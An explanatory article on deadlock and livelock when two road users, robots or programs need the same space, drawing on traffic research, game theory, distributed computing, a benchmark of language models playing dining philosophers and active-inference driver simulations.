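# Deadlock between two agents who need the same space and cannot tell who will yield

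## What is a space-sharing conflict, and when is it a deadlock?

When two drivers, pedestrians or robots head for the same space, one of them has to go first. Most of the time they settle the order without much thought. Sometimes both stop, or both keep changing their plans, and a space that either could use stays empty. Traffic psychologists, game theorists, roboticists and computer scientists have all studied such failures, but they do not all mean the same thing by "deadlock".

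Two cars, A and B, approach each other at right angles where two country lanes cross, with no signs, lights or road markings. Britain's Highway Code, in the part titled *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to look out for "unmarked junctions where nobody has priority", such as this one. The cars are about the same distance from the crossing and moving at about the same speed, and both drivers want to go straight on.

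The two drivers are in a space-sharing conflict. The term comes from *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as an observable situation from which it is reasonable to infer that at least two road users intend to be in the same region of space at the same time in the near future. Observers can disagree about whether there is a conflict. If a pedestrian walks towards the road looking at a phone, A's driver may think the conflict is obvious, while the pedestrian, who has not seen the car, is unaware of any conflict. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian is about to stop may call it a potential conflict. The conflict ends for a given observer when that observer no longer thinks the two intend to use the space at the same time, either because someone changed course or speed or because the observer learned something new.

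A space-sharing conflict does not require an imminent collision. The older notion of a "traffic conflict", which Amundsen and Hydén defined in 1977, requires two road users to be so close that they will collide if their movements stay unchanged. Each kind of conflict can occur without the other. A car rolling towards a red light may be on a collision course with crossing traffic, but an observer who expects it to stop will see no space-sharing conflict. If cars A and B both brake early and get stuck at the edge of an empty crossing, they are still in a space-sharing conflict, but not in a traffic conflict, because they will not collide if they both stay still.

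A conflict becomes an interaction, in the terms of Markkula and colleagues, when an observer can interpret the behaviour of at least two road users as a response to it. One is not enough. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a driver goes past without slowing or looking, only the pedestrian has adapted, and the two have not interacted. (Unless, that is, the driver saw the pedestrian and then looked away on purpose, to make it plain that the car would not stop. The authors allow for this.)

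Road users can communicate implicitly or explicitly. Implicit communication is behaviour that changes a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or a request, such as when A brakes early or A's driver turns to look at B. Explicit communication changes neither movement nor perception and works only as a message, like a hand gesture, the horn or a flash of the headlights. Implicit communication does not have to be intended. If a driver slows down merely to get a better view, B may take it for an offer to wait. Other people can see how an automated car moves, but they typically cannot see what it is detecting, because its sensors do not visibly turn towards things as a driver's head does.

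### Deadlock, livelock and legal deadlock

A and B are in a deadlock if both stop at the crossing and neither proceeds, although either could if the other let it. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019), a paper on automated cars that choose their acceleration by solving a game, formally defines a deadlock as a situation in which no vehicle decides to go and every vehicle waits for another to take the lead. Its test is that all speeds are zero and the vehicle has predicted everyone's acceleration precisely. The second condition rules out misprediction as the cause, since each car can correctly predict that the others will stay put and still not go.

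Now suppose that both cars creep forward, both brake, and both creep forward again. This is a livelock, because they keep moving but neither gets past. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives the example of two warehouse machines that need the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and backs away to let the other in. If they repeat this indefinitely, they stay busy without ever reaching the shelf. Two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side of a corridor are also in a livelock, though it usually ends quickly. Müller uses "oscillation" only for patterns that return to where they began. A livelock need not do that, since agents can keep dodging each other in new ways. Unlike a deadlock, a livelock can't be detected by testing for zero speed.

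In a legal deadlock, the rules require every driver to yield to another, whether or not anyone is actually stuck. At some German T-junctions, for example, three cars that arrive together must each give way to one of the others, so none can go without breaking a duty to yield. Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, use "deadlock situation" for this configuration of rules and state that they do not mean a standstill. The crossing of A and B is a different case because no rule settles who must yield, so either driver may lawfully go. The literature does not always distinguish the two cases. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*, apply the same label to a narrow passage where two oncoming drivers meet and neither has the right of way.

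### Waiting for each other, or refusing to give way

Two stationary cars look much the same whatever brought them to a halt. But they may be there for opposite reasons.

In mutual waiting, each agent expects or wants the other to go first. Strelau and colleagues describe how an automated car could cause this by stopping to let everyone else go, which looks like the safest policy. If the other driver is also cautious and means to yield, neither moves.

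In mutual insistence, each agent wants to go first and neither backs down. This can happen when two cars meet nose to nose on a single-track road. Under the *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should give way to traffic coming uphill where possible and reverse to a passing place if necessary. If each driver thinks the other should reverse, they can remain stuck for some time. Two people shouting at each other over a parking space, which Markkula and colleagues give as an example of an unusually obvious conflict, are also in mutual insistence.

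If A and B are merely waiting, both would accept either order, so one believable sign from either driver would be enough to settle who goes first. The drivers on the single-track road already understand each other, so telling each what the other wants would not help. One of them has to give something up, and which one does depends on what each stands to lose.

### Why computer deadlock is a poor model for mutual waiting

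In computing, deadlock has a stricter meaning. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, studied programs that compete for resources such as files and disk drives, and listed four conditions that together produce a deadlock:

1. Each task needs exclusive control of its resources.
2. Tasks hold on to the resources they have while they wait for more.
3. Nobody can forcibly take a resource from a task before the task has finished with it.
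4. There is a closed chain of tasks, in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Their example is a traffic jam. Cars drive around the four sides of a square, and a car blocks each corner. If each patch of road is a resource, all four conditions for deadlock hold. Two cars cannot share a patch, no car can leave its patch until the next one is free, no outside agent can lift a car away, and because the cars travel in a loop, each waits for the one ahead.

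A and B meet Coffman's first condition, since the crossing has room for only one of them at a time. They don't meet the second, because neither car is holding the crossing, and the bit of lane each one occupies is of no use to the other. There is therefore nothing to take away and no closed chain of held resources, so mutual waiting at an empty crossing is not a deadlock in Coffman's sense. The cars stay put because each driver believes the other might go.

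The cars on the single-track road fit the computing definition much better, because each occupies the stretch of road that the other needs. One remedy Coffman and colleagues discuss is to make a task that cannot get its next resource release what it already has and ask again later. On a narrow lane, that amounts to reversing. The remedy does not apply at the empty crossing, because there is nothing to release.

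*A-DRIVE* (2022), a paper on getting automated vehicles out of deadlocks, defines deadlock as each vehicle waiting for another "around and/or inside" a shared piece of road, which covers two cases. If the vehicles are all still around the space, they only need to settle who goes first. But if one has already passed its stop line and is blocking the others, it has to back up before they can move.

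A closer computing equivalent of mutual waiting is what Müller calls a "communication deadlock", in which work halts because information does not arrive, as when a warehouse worker waits for an instruction that never comes. The situation of A and B differs slightly, because no message between them has gone missing; neither has sent one that settles who goes first.

### Leads, time gaps and intentions

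So far A and B have been about equally far from the crossing. In practice one of them usually has a lead, which one can state in metres or in seconds. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, simulated two cars on crossing paths, both starting at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). In one setting A starts 65 m from the crossing and B starts 70 m away. At constant speed A arrives after 6.5 seconds and B after 7, so a lead of 5 m equals a time gap of half a second. In general, for distances *d* and speeds *v*:

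time gap = *d*<sub>B</sub> / *v*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub> / *v*<sub>A</sub>

When the speeds are equal, this is the lead in metres divided by the speed. Here the half-second lead is five metres, roughly the length of a car, so B would probably clip the back of A if neither driver changed speed.

The two measures can also disagree. If B drives at 12 metres per second instead of 10, it arrives after about 5.8 seconds, ahead of A, despite starting 5 m further back. The conversion from distance to time also depends on the cars continuing to move. At 2 metres per second, a 5 m lead equals 2.5 seconds, but at a standstill the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. One car may still be visibly nearer, but no one can tell from its position when it will arrive. A near-tie is an approach in which the lead is too small to make clear who will arrive first.

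A driver in a near-tie can be unsure where the other car is and how fast it is going, and also unsure what its driver intends to do. The model of Schumann and colleagues keeps these two uncertainties separate. Each simulated car maintains a belief (a probability distribution) about the other's position and speed, and uses it to generate a range of movements the other might make next. A better view of the other car reduces uncertainty about its position and speed but may do little to show what its driver intends. In one run, the cars started level, braked about equally hard and came to rest after 8.6 seconds. Each then treated it as likely that the other would accelerate into the crossing. Even a perfect measurement of the other car's speed would not have ruled this out, because a stationary car can still pull away.

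Uncertainty about intention can be mutual in a way that uncertainty about position cannot. B has a definite position, even if A knows it badly and B does not know A's. But B's intention may depend on what B expects A to do, and A's on what A expects B to do. If each plans to go if the other waits, neither has a settled intention for the other to discover, however closely it looks.

The two kinds of uncertainty reinforce each other. In another simulated run, Schumann and colleagues gave both cars a stop sign and the rule that whichever is closer goes first. Each car made a final judgment of who had priority once it had stopped. Because their perception lagged slightly behind events, each car concluded that the other was closer. This small error about position made each car firmly and wrongly expect the other to go, so both stood still.

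### How a deadlock can end

Programs in a computer deadlock stay stuck until something outside them intervenes. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) treats deadlock on the road as an intermediate outcome, a momentary state in which the parties have stopped to avoid a collision before the encounter continues. The taxonomy sorts road users' actions by whether they initially follow the right-of-way rule and whether they then respond to each other.

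In their example a pedestrian with the right of way steps onto a crosswalk just as a turning car starts to drive across it. Each notices the other, and each stops to let the other go. Sarkar and colleagues list four things that can happen next:

- The one with the right of way goes.
- The one without it goes.
- Both go at the same time.
- One of them takes another path. In the example, the pedestrian walks round the back of the car.

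Fewer of these possibilities apply at the unmarked crossing. Nobody has the right of way, so the first two become "one of them goes", and no rule determines which. A driver who has to keep to a lane also cannot go around behind the other. For the single-track road, reversing would be worth adding to the list. *A-DRIVE* includes it among the ways to recover, but the taxonomy, which was built for fixed conflict points such as intersections and roundabouts, leaves it out.

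The third item, in which both parties set off together, is an attempt to end the deadlock that may not succeed. Setting off together is what made the pedestrian and the car stop in the first place, and if they respond to each other in the same way, they will stop again. If this repeats enough times, it becomes a livelock. Waiting longer does not necessarily help either. Sarkar and colleagues distinguish a road user who gives up the right of way but takes it back if the other keeps waiting from one who keeps waiting regardless. If the second kind meets a driver who is equally determined to be polite, neither will move, and a deadlock that might have been brief will continue.

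## Why can two sensible agents fail to settle who goes first?

The two drivers at the unmarked crossing can both end up waiting even when neither is careless or stubborn and each reasons correctly about the other. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why.

Suppose drivers A and B must each choose, once and at the same moment, whether to go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 0 and the one who yields gets −1 for the short delay. If both yield, both lose time and still have to settle the order, so each gets −2. If both go, they collide and each gets −100. The numbers are only illustrative. In each cell below, the first number is A's.

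| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| **A yields** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

If B yields, A gets 0 by going and −2 by yielding, so A should go. If B goes, A gets −100 by going and −1 by yielding, so A should yield. The same holds for B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, "A first" and "B first". Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. The driver who goes first gets 0 and the other gets −1, but either driver would rather go second than have both wait.

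Nothing in the table favours either of these outcomes. Any argument A's driver could find for going first is an equally good argument for B's driver going first. A shared cue such as a traffic light would settle the order (game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium), but this crossing has none.

If neither driver can tell which part to play, the natural place to look is an equilibrium in which both behave alike. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. Then the two choices are worth, on average:

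- going: −100*p*
- yielding: −1 × *p* − 2 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 2

A driver who randomizes between going and yielding must expect the same payoff from each, because otherwise the driver would always choose the better one. Setting the two expected payoffs equal gives 101*p* = 2, so each driver goes with probability 2/101, or about 2%. Both then yield with probability (99/101)², or about 96%. Exactly one goes in just under 4% of encounters, and both go in about one in 2,550.

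Each driver's expected payoff from this is −1.98, nearly twice as bad as the −1 the second driver gets when the order is clear.

The two drivers get stuck mainly because they have no way to act differently from each other, not because they are selfish. Suppose they cared only about their joint result and could agree in advance on any probability *p* of going, as long as both used the same one. Each would then expect −2 + 3*p* − 101*p*², which reaches its maximum of −1.978 at *p* = 3/202, so they would gain almost nothing.

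A costlier collision makes mutual waiting more likely. If a collision costs *C* instead of 100, the same calculation gives *p* = 2/(*C* + 1):

| Cost of a collision | Each goes | Both yield | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 67% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 96% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.0004% |

A higher penalty for a collision makes the crossing safer but leaves the drivers stuck more often. A higher penalty for a standstill has the opposite effect. If the penalty for both yielding is 10 instead of 2, and the collision penalty is again 100, each driver goes with probability 10/109 and both yield about 82% of the time.

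The calculation helps explain why two strangers in the same position, with no cue to tell them apart, would mostly wait. It is less useful as a forecast, because drivers do not choose at random with fixed probabilities. In the mixed equilibrium, each party's probability of going also depends on the other's payoffs, since it has to keep the other indifferent between going and waiting. If a pedestrian would lose 1,000 in a collision and a driver 100, the pedestrian goes with probability 2/101 and the driver with probability 2/1,001. The pedestrian has more to lose but goes about ten times as often, and few pedestrians behave like that.

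### Why this is not quite Chicken

Writers on traffic often call this situation Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. An important difference is that in Chicken, yielding together is a draw, which is better for each player than yielding alone. In the version in *Review of Strategic Situations*, a list of standard two-player games, both players get 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets −2 and the other gets +2. If they crash, each gets −10.

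In Chicken, a driver does better when both yield than when he yields alone, but at the crossing the order is reversed. A driver who yields alone loses a moment, while two drivers who both yield lose more time and still haven't settled who goes first. Mutual yielding is therefore the failure we need to explain at the crossing, although it is a tolerable result in Chicken.

The crossing game matches one that Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, identified from the order of the payoffs alone. Of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each, twelve look the same to both players. In eight of those twelve, both players prefer the same outcome, so there is no conflict. Rapoport classified the other four by what happens when one player alone departs from the cautious outcome, in which each player avoids its own worst result.

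An agent that goes at the crossing risks −100, while one that yields risks only −2, so if both are cautious, both yield. If A alone switches to going, A's payoff rises from −2 to 0 and B's rises from −2 to −1. Both gain, but A gains more. If both switch, both lose badly. A therefore fits Rapoport's description of a "leader", which makes the crossing game Leader. In textbook Chicken, the player who switches alone gains at the other's expense and is therefore an "exploiter".

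A driver who sets off while the other waits takes advantage of the other driver in Chicken but does them a favour in Leader.

In some narrow spaces, the penalty for going together is smaller. Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Courtesy Game*, studied two cars at a narrowing where both are only slowed down if they enter at the same time. Both waiting is then the worst outcome, and a driver never does worse by driving than by waiting. In their laboratory version, a player who drove while the other waited earned 20 points, and the one who waited earned 10. If both drove, each earned 10, and if both waited, neither earned anything. Some participants played ten rounds with the same partner, while others had a new partner each round.

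A few fixed pairs worked out that they could take turns. But fixed partners also waited for each other more often than strangers did, so overall they were not significantly better off. The game had no crashes, so fear of a crash cannot explain these failures.

### When neither will back down

In mutual insistence, unlike the cases so far, neither driver will accept going second, at least at first. Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, propose that automated vehicles in conflict first share what they observe, then their strategies, then their goals, and negotiate over which goals to sacrifice only if all that fails. Mutual waiting should end at the second step, once one car has a plan to announce. Two drivers facing each other on a single-track road have to reach the fourth step and negotiate over which goals to sacrifice.

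If two drivers cannot negotiate, each can only wait for the other to give in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974 to describe animal contests. Suppose going first is worth *v* to each driver, each loses *c* for every second of standoff, and the standoff ends when one gives in.

As before, there are unequal equilibria. If both know that A will never reverse, B does best to reverse at once, and nobody wastes any time. But two drivers in the same position again have no way to choose who should be the stubborn one. To find the equilibrium in which they behave alike, take a driver who is deciding whether to hold out for one more short moment, d*t*:

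- Holding out costs *c* d*t*.
- If the other driver concedes at a rate of *λ* per second, the chance that it does so in that moment is *λ* d*t*, and the prize is *v*. The expected gain is *vλ* d*t*.

The driver is indifferent when these are equal, which gives *λ* = *c*/*v*. Each driver concedes at this constant rate, however long the standoff has lasted. Either driver can end the standoff, so it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*v* and lasts *v*/(2*c*) on average.

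With *v* = 10 and *c* = 1, each driver has about a 10% chance of conceding each second, and the average standoff lasts 5 seconds. About one in seven standoffs lasts longer than 10 seconds, and about one in 55 lasts longer than 20.

On average, the two drivers' waiting uses up the whole prize. Each has an even chance of winning 10 but loses time worth 5 on average, so the expected gain is zero, the same as from conceding immediately.

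In practice one driver rarely knows how much of a hurry the other is in. Say that each driver's *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and that each knows only its own. Drivers then no longer need to randomise. Each can choose a time to give up that depends on its own urgency, with more urgent drivers holding out longer. Once everyone with an urgency below *v* would have conceded, the other driver's urgency must lie between *v* and 20. Balancing costs against gains as before gives the rate at which the giving-up time *t* should rise with urgency:

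*t*′(*v*) = *v* / (*c*(20 − *v*))

Adding this up from zero to *v* shows that a driver with urgency *v* gives up at time (20 ln(20/(20 − *v*)) − *v*)/*c*. With *c* = 1, that is 0.8 seconds for an urgency of 5, 3.9 seconds for 10, and 12.7 seconds for 15.

The more urgent driver now always goes first, whereas in the earlier version luck decided the winner. As the wait goes on, each driver can rule out more of the lower levels of urgency for the other. The average standoff is also shorter, at about 3.3 seconds. Standoffs are long only when both drivers are in a hurry. Two drivers with an urgency of 18 each would wait for 28 seconds, even though each had correctly inferred that the other was very eager to go first.

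### Approaching one step at a time

Real drivers watch each other and adjust as they approach a crossing, rather than making a single choice at its edge. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) presents a model of this, called Sequential Chicken, for an automated vehicle that meets another vehicle at an unsigned intersection or a pedestrian who wants to cross.

Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, compare the problem of who goes first to a board game. Two players move towards the same point along lines of squares. On every turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). Each player is penalised for every turn the journey takes, and separately if they collide. They cannot steer or signal, so each learns about the other only from its position.

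Each turn is a small game like the one in the table above, except that its payoffs are the values of the positions the moves lead to. The solution therefore starts at the end and works back, using the values of later positions to calculate the best choices for each earlier turn. Despite the model's name, a turn resembles Leader more than Chicken, because a player who slows down alone can then drive on freely, while one who slows down at the same time as the other loses just as much ground and is still in conflict.

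*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a version of the game in which two players collide if both are within the last two squares, numbered 1 and 0. If both are on square 2, they can't avoid colliding, because any move takes them both into those squares. If both are on square 3, they avoid a collision only by choosing different speeds. If both go slow, they land on square 2 together, and if both go fast, they land on square 1. With a heavy enough penalty for colliding, each player on square 3 should choose either speed with nearly equal probability, so they collide about half the time.

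Players who start further back have more turns on which their choices might differ. The tie breaks as soon as one goes slow while the other goes fast, and the faster one passes first. According to Soni and Fox, each player's chance of yielding rises towards one half as the two get closer. The chance that neither has yielded shrinks but never reaches zero.

Like the crossing game, this one has several equilibria, and players who cannot communicate need to arrive at the same one. *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, explains a method for doing this. It discards, where possible, the equilibria that treat the players differently. It then mixes the remaining strategies in equal parts and lets each simulated player adjust repeatedly to the other until they settle. This is reasonable for strangers, but it discards the equilibria in which one player reliably gives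 way.

Fox and colleagues conclude that if position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both parties must include a non-zero probability of letting a collision happen. Another argument is that a vehicle needs some credible threat, because if it always stops, people learn that they can step in front of it, and it never gets anywhere. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close might be enough of a threat.

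The conclusion also depends on the players being unable to stop. Two players who keep yielding to each other still move forward one square at a time until they collide, which is why Camara and colleagues describe two polite road users as almost as dangerous as two dominant ones. Real drivers can stop, and if the players could too, much of the model's collision risk would presumably become a risk of standstill.

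Experiments with people support the model's general pattern better than its numbers. In the first, eight pairs played it on a board with numbered cards, and their choices implied that they cared more about saving time than about avoiding a collision. Nine more pairs then played it by walking on a floor grid, where a collision seemed to bother them about as much as losing two thirds of a turn. Most recently, Soni and Fox had 27 pedestrians each cross 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle that moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could cut the power.

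The pedestrians became more likely to have yielded as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But in the best fit, they treated a collision as only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people knew they would not get hurt, and that the figure may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. The model also predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time in the last metre, but nearly all of them did.

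The grid is partly responsible for the deadlock. Soni and Fox point out that with tiny squares and perfect knowledge of each other's position, one player would always be slightly closer and should go first. When two players are on the same square, one is still slightly ahead, but they cannot tell which.

### Why identical agents stay stuck

One can prove that some pairs of agents will never settle the order, whatever their payoffs. Suppose A and B run the same program, start in the same internal state and act in step. Each works out its next state and action from its current state and what it sees of the other:

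(next state, action) = *f*(current state, observation)

Suppose the two agents' states match at some step, and each sees the same thing when it looks at the other. Both apply the same function *f* to the same inputs, so they take the same action, end up in the same next state, and again see the same thing when they look at each other. Since they matched at the start, they match at every later step, and there is never a step at which only one of them goes.

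If the two agents avoid collision, they can only stand still together or keep changing plans together. This is why Müller's two warehouse machines could in principle back away from the same shelf indefinitely.

The assumption that both agents see the same thing is more restrictive than it looks. When two cars meet where lanes cross at right angles, one has the other on its right, while the second has the first on its left. A program can use this difference to tell them apart. With four cars, one on each arm, every car has another on its right, so the difference disappears.

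Computer scientists have proved more general versions of this result. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed in *Local and global properties in networks of processors* that identical processors in a symmetric network cannot be sure of electing a single leader if they follow a deterministic procedure. In 1981 Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin applied similar reasoning to the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about sharing resources. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

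In *On the advantages of free choice*, Lehmann and Rabin proved that no deterministic solution to the dining philosophers problem works if all the philosophers follow the same rule and have no central coordinator. They also found a solution that uses coin tosses. Each philosopher picks at random which fork to take first, and puts it back if the other is not available. With probability 1, some philosopher eventually eats.

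Randomness works for A and B as well. Suppose that in each round both independently go with probability *q*. Exactly one goes if A goes and B does not, or the reverse, so the chance of success is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

If each agent independently yields with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one yields is highest at *q* = ½, where they succeed half the time. If they can keep trying, fewer than one pair in a thousand will still be stuck after ten rounds. This works only if their choices are independent. Two identical cars that run the same random number generator from the same seed will make the same choice every round and stay stuck.

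This works well on a computer network. If two machines transmit at once, their messages garble each other, so each waits a random time and tries again. On a road, if both agents go at once, they may crash. Of the encounters in which anyone moves, both move in a fraction *q*/(2 − *q*), which is one in three at *q* = ½. At the 2/101 from the crossing game, it is one in 100, but it takes 25 rounds on average before anyone goes. Reducing the fraction to one in a million would mean an average wait of about 250,000 rounds, or nearly three days at one round per second.

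Agents on a road cannot safely choose at random whether to commit to crossing. They need a first move that they can take back. For example, each car could wait for a random time of up to 10 seconds and then start to edge forward, unless the other has already moved. If it takes a second to notice the other car moving, both will start within a second of each other 19% of the time. As long as they can still brake, they only have to try again. Some vehicle controllers break ties at random in a similar way.

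### Language models at the philosophers' table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models can solve the dining philosophers problem without a prescribed rule. Five copies of the same model played the philosophers. Each could grab its left or right fork, release its forks, or wait. After a meal, both forks went back on the table automatically. An episode lasted up to 30 time steps.

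In the simultaneous condition, all five chose at once. In the sequential condition, they took turns, and each could see the result of the previous move. By default, the researchers told them to avoid deadlock but not how to do it. The researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes per model in each condition and also tested agents that picked legal actions at random.

| Agent | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
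|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0.0% |

When the agents chose simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than the random agents did, although the gap for GPT-5.2 could be chance because there were so few episodes. The symmetry proof does not strictly apply, because language models' answers are partly random. But copies of one model that reason the same way may often reach the same conclusion, and so deadlock more often than agents that choose at random.

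Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the clearest exception. It spent about 36% of its actions waiting, against 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many of its episodes ran out of time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted those episodes as deadlocks, along with any time step at which all the forks were taken and no philosopher had two. A philosopher could still release a fork at that point, so some of the deadlocks in the table might have been temporary.

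In the simultaneous condition, three changes reduced deadlock in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst. Telling it to vary its timing at random cut deadlock from 90% to 0%, as did a rule that even-numbered philosophers should start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. The fixed rule was more efficient, with 0.733 meals per time step against 0.275 for random timing. Merely asking each copy to predict what its neighbours would do reduced deadlock to 5%.

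One round of messages before each action barely reduced deadlock, which still occurred 86.7% of the time, while three rounds eliminated it. With a single round, the philosophers may all announce the same plan at once. Doubling their number to ten cut deadlock to 10%, because ten philosophers are less likely to end up holding one fork each.

These results concern shared resources, not physical space. A philosopher holds one fork while waiting for another, so the problem is more like the single-track road than the empty crossing. Two philosophers who reach for the same fork do not crash, and neither can inch towards it to see how the other reacts. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The rates are a poor guide to how often two automated cars would get stuck, but they are good evidence that capable agents who must choose at the same time do not automatically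 find a way to act differently from each other.

### When the tie is not exact

The symmetry proof covers only perfect ties, and no two cars are ever perfectly level. But Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that two cars with a slight difference between them still cannot always settle the order promptly.

The name comes from a story about a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) is the donkey's position at time *t* if it started at *x*. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(0) = 0 and *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in where the donkey starts makes only a small change in where it is later. The donkey's position at time *t* must therefore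 pass through every value between 0 and 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. So however large *t* is, some range of starting points leaves the donkey still between the bales.

In general, if a choice between separate options depends on something that varies continuously, no fixed amount of time guarantees a decision in every case. Lamport's example is a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. A driver who arrives early enough gets across before the train, and one who arrives late enough waits. By continuity, some arrival time in between leaves the car on the track when the train comes.

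Two people who walk towards each other and must each choose a side can always avoid a collision by stopping, but there is no limit to how long they might take to pass.

Adding a rule such as "if in doubt, stop" does not help, because the driver then has to decide whether there is doubt, and that decision has borderline cases of its own. Noise does not remove the problem either. A random vibration will knock a balanced ball off a knife edge, but it is just as likely to steady a ball that was about to fall. Noise can prevent anyone from setting up an endless delay on purpose, though one could still happen by accident. Coin tosses work despite this because enough rounds make the chance of A and B being stuck as small as one likes, even though no number of rounds guarantees that they will finish.

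Long delays can still be extremely rare under this principle, as Lamport also notes. Computer chips have the same problem when an outside signal arrives just as the chip is checking for it. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that the chip still has not settled falls exponentially with time, so engineers can make failure negligible by allowing a little longer. Lamport considers it an open question whether this kind of indecision in drivers has ever caused an accident at a railway crossing.

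The same reasoning applies to a near-tie on the road if the gap between the two cars grows. Suppose a small lead doubles every half second as each driver responds to the other. It grows about a thousandfold in 5 seconds and about a millionfold in 10, so only an extremely close tie would last that long. But if both drivers brake because they are unsure who is ahead, the car in front may lose its lead just when the other driver needs to see it.

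## How does a near-tie turn into a standstill, and what gets simulated drivers out of it?

The simulations by Schumann and colleagues, released in April 2026 and revised in May, show how a small lead can fail to settle who goes first. The work, from Delft University of Technology and the driverless taxi company Waymo, puts two copies of the same driver model on crossing roads. In the baseline, each driver's only cue is the other's movement. Other versions add a stop sign and a priority rule, or signals, or all three.

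Each of these drivers predicts where the other car might go and looks for a plan that avoids it. Unlike the players in the crossing game, neither works out what the other expects it to do.

### Active inference

The driver model applies active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience. Its central idea is that living things perceive and act in ways that keep their surprise low over time. "Surprise" has a technical meaning here. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), which uses the framework to describe translators at work, defines it as the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability:

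surprise(*o*) = −ln *P*(*o*)

An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9.

These probabilities cover what an agent prefers as well as what it expects. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, illustrate this with a fish, which both expects and prefers to feel water around it. A fish on a beach is in a surprising state until it gets back in the water. In the same sense, a driver expects to keep up speed, stay in lane and not hit anything. A crash is very surprising in the model, even if the driver saw it coming for several seconds.

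An agent cannot know how surprising the future will be, so it compares plans by an estimate called expected free energy. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), a paper about people looking at data visualisations, writes it as the difference between two terms:

expected free energy = expected violation of preferences − expected information gain

The agent chooses the plan with the lowest total, which is the plan's score for violated preferences minus the value of the information it brings. Suppose that driving on scores 3.0 for violated preferences and brings no information, while slowing down for a better view scores 3.2 but brings information worth 0.5. The totals are 3.0 and 2.7, so the agent slows down. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) used this trade-off in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* to model drivers who pass an object that blocks their view, or who divide their glances between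 the road and another task.

### One cycle of a simulated driver

At each time step, a driver in the two-car model goes through the following cycle:

1. **Observe.** The driver takes in the positions and speeds of both cars and updates its belief about them. The belief is a set of samples, each of which is one possible state of the road.
2. **Predict.** The driver moves every sample forward in time. The other car carries on roughly as it is, with random variation, which gives a spread of possible futures. Futures in which the other car breaks a norm, for example by speeding, get much less weight.
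3. **Check the current plan.** The driver compares how well the plan is likely to turn out with the best possible result, and adds the shortfall to a running total.
4. **Re-plan if necessary.** If the total reaches 1, the driver samples new plans, narrows the search towards the most promising ones, and adopts the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Otherwise it keeps the old plan and adds one more action to the end.
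5. **Act.** The driver carries out the first action of the plan, and the cycle starts again.

The running total *E* is the accumulated surprise:

*E*<sub>new</sub> = *E*<sub>old</sub> + *λ* × (best possible score − expected score of the current plan)

The factor *λ* sets how quickly surprise builds up. The driver re-plans after ten steps if the risk of a collision adds 0.1 at every step, and after 34 if it adds only 0.03. This delay represents human reaction time, and it lets a driver follow an outdated plan before changing it.

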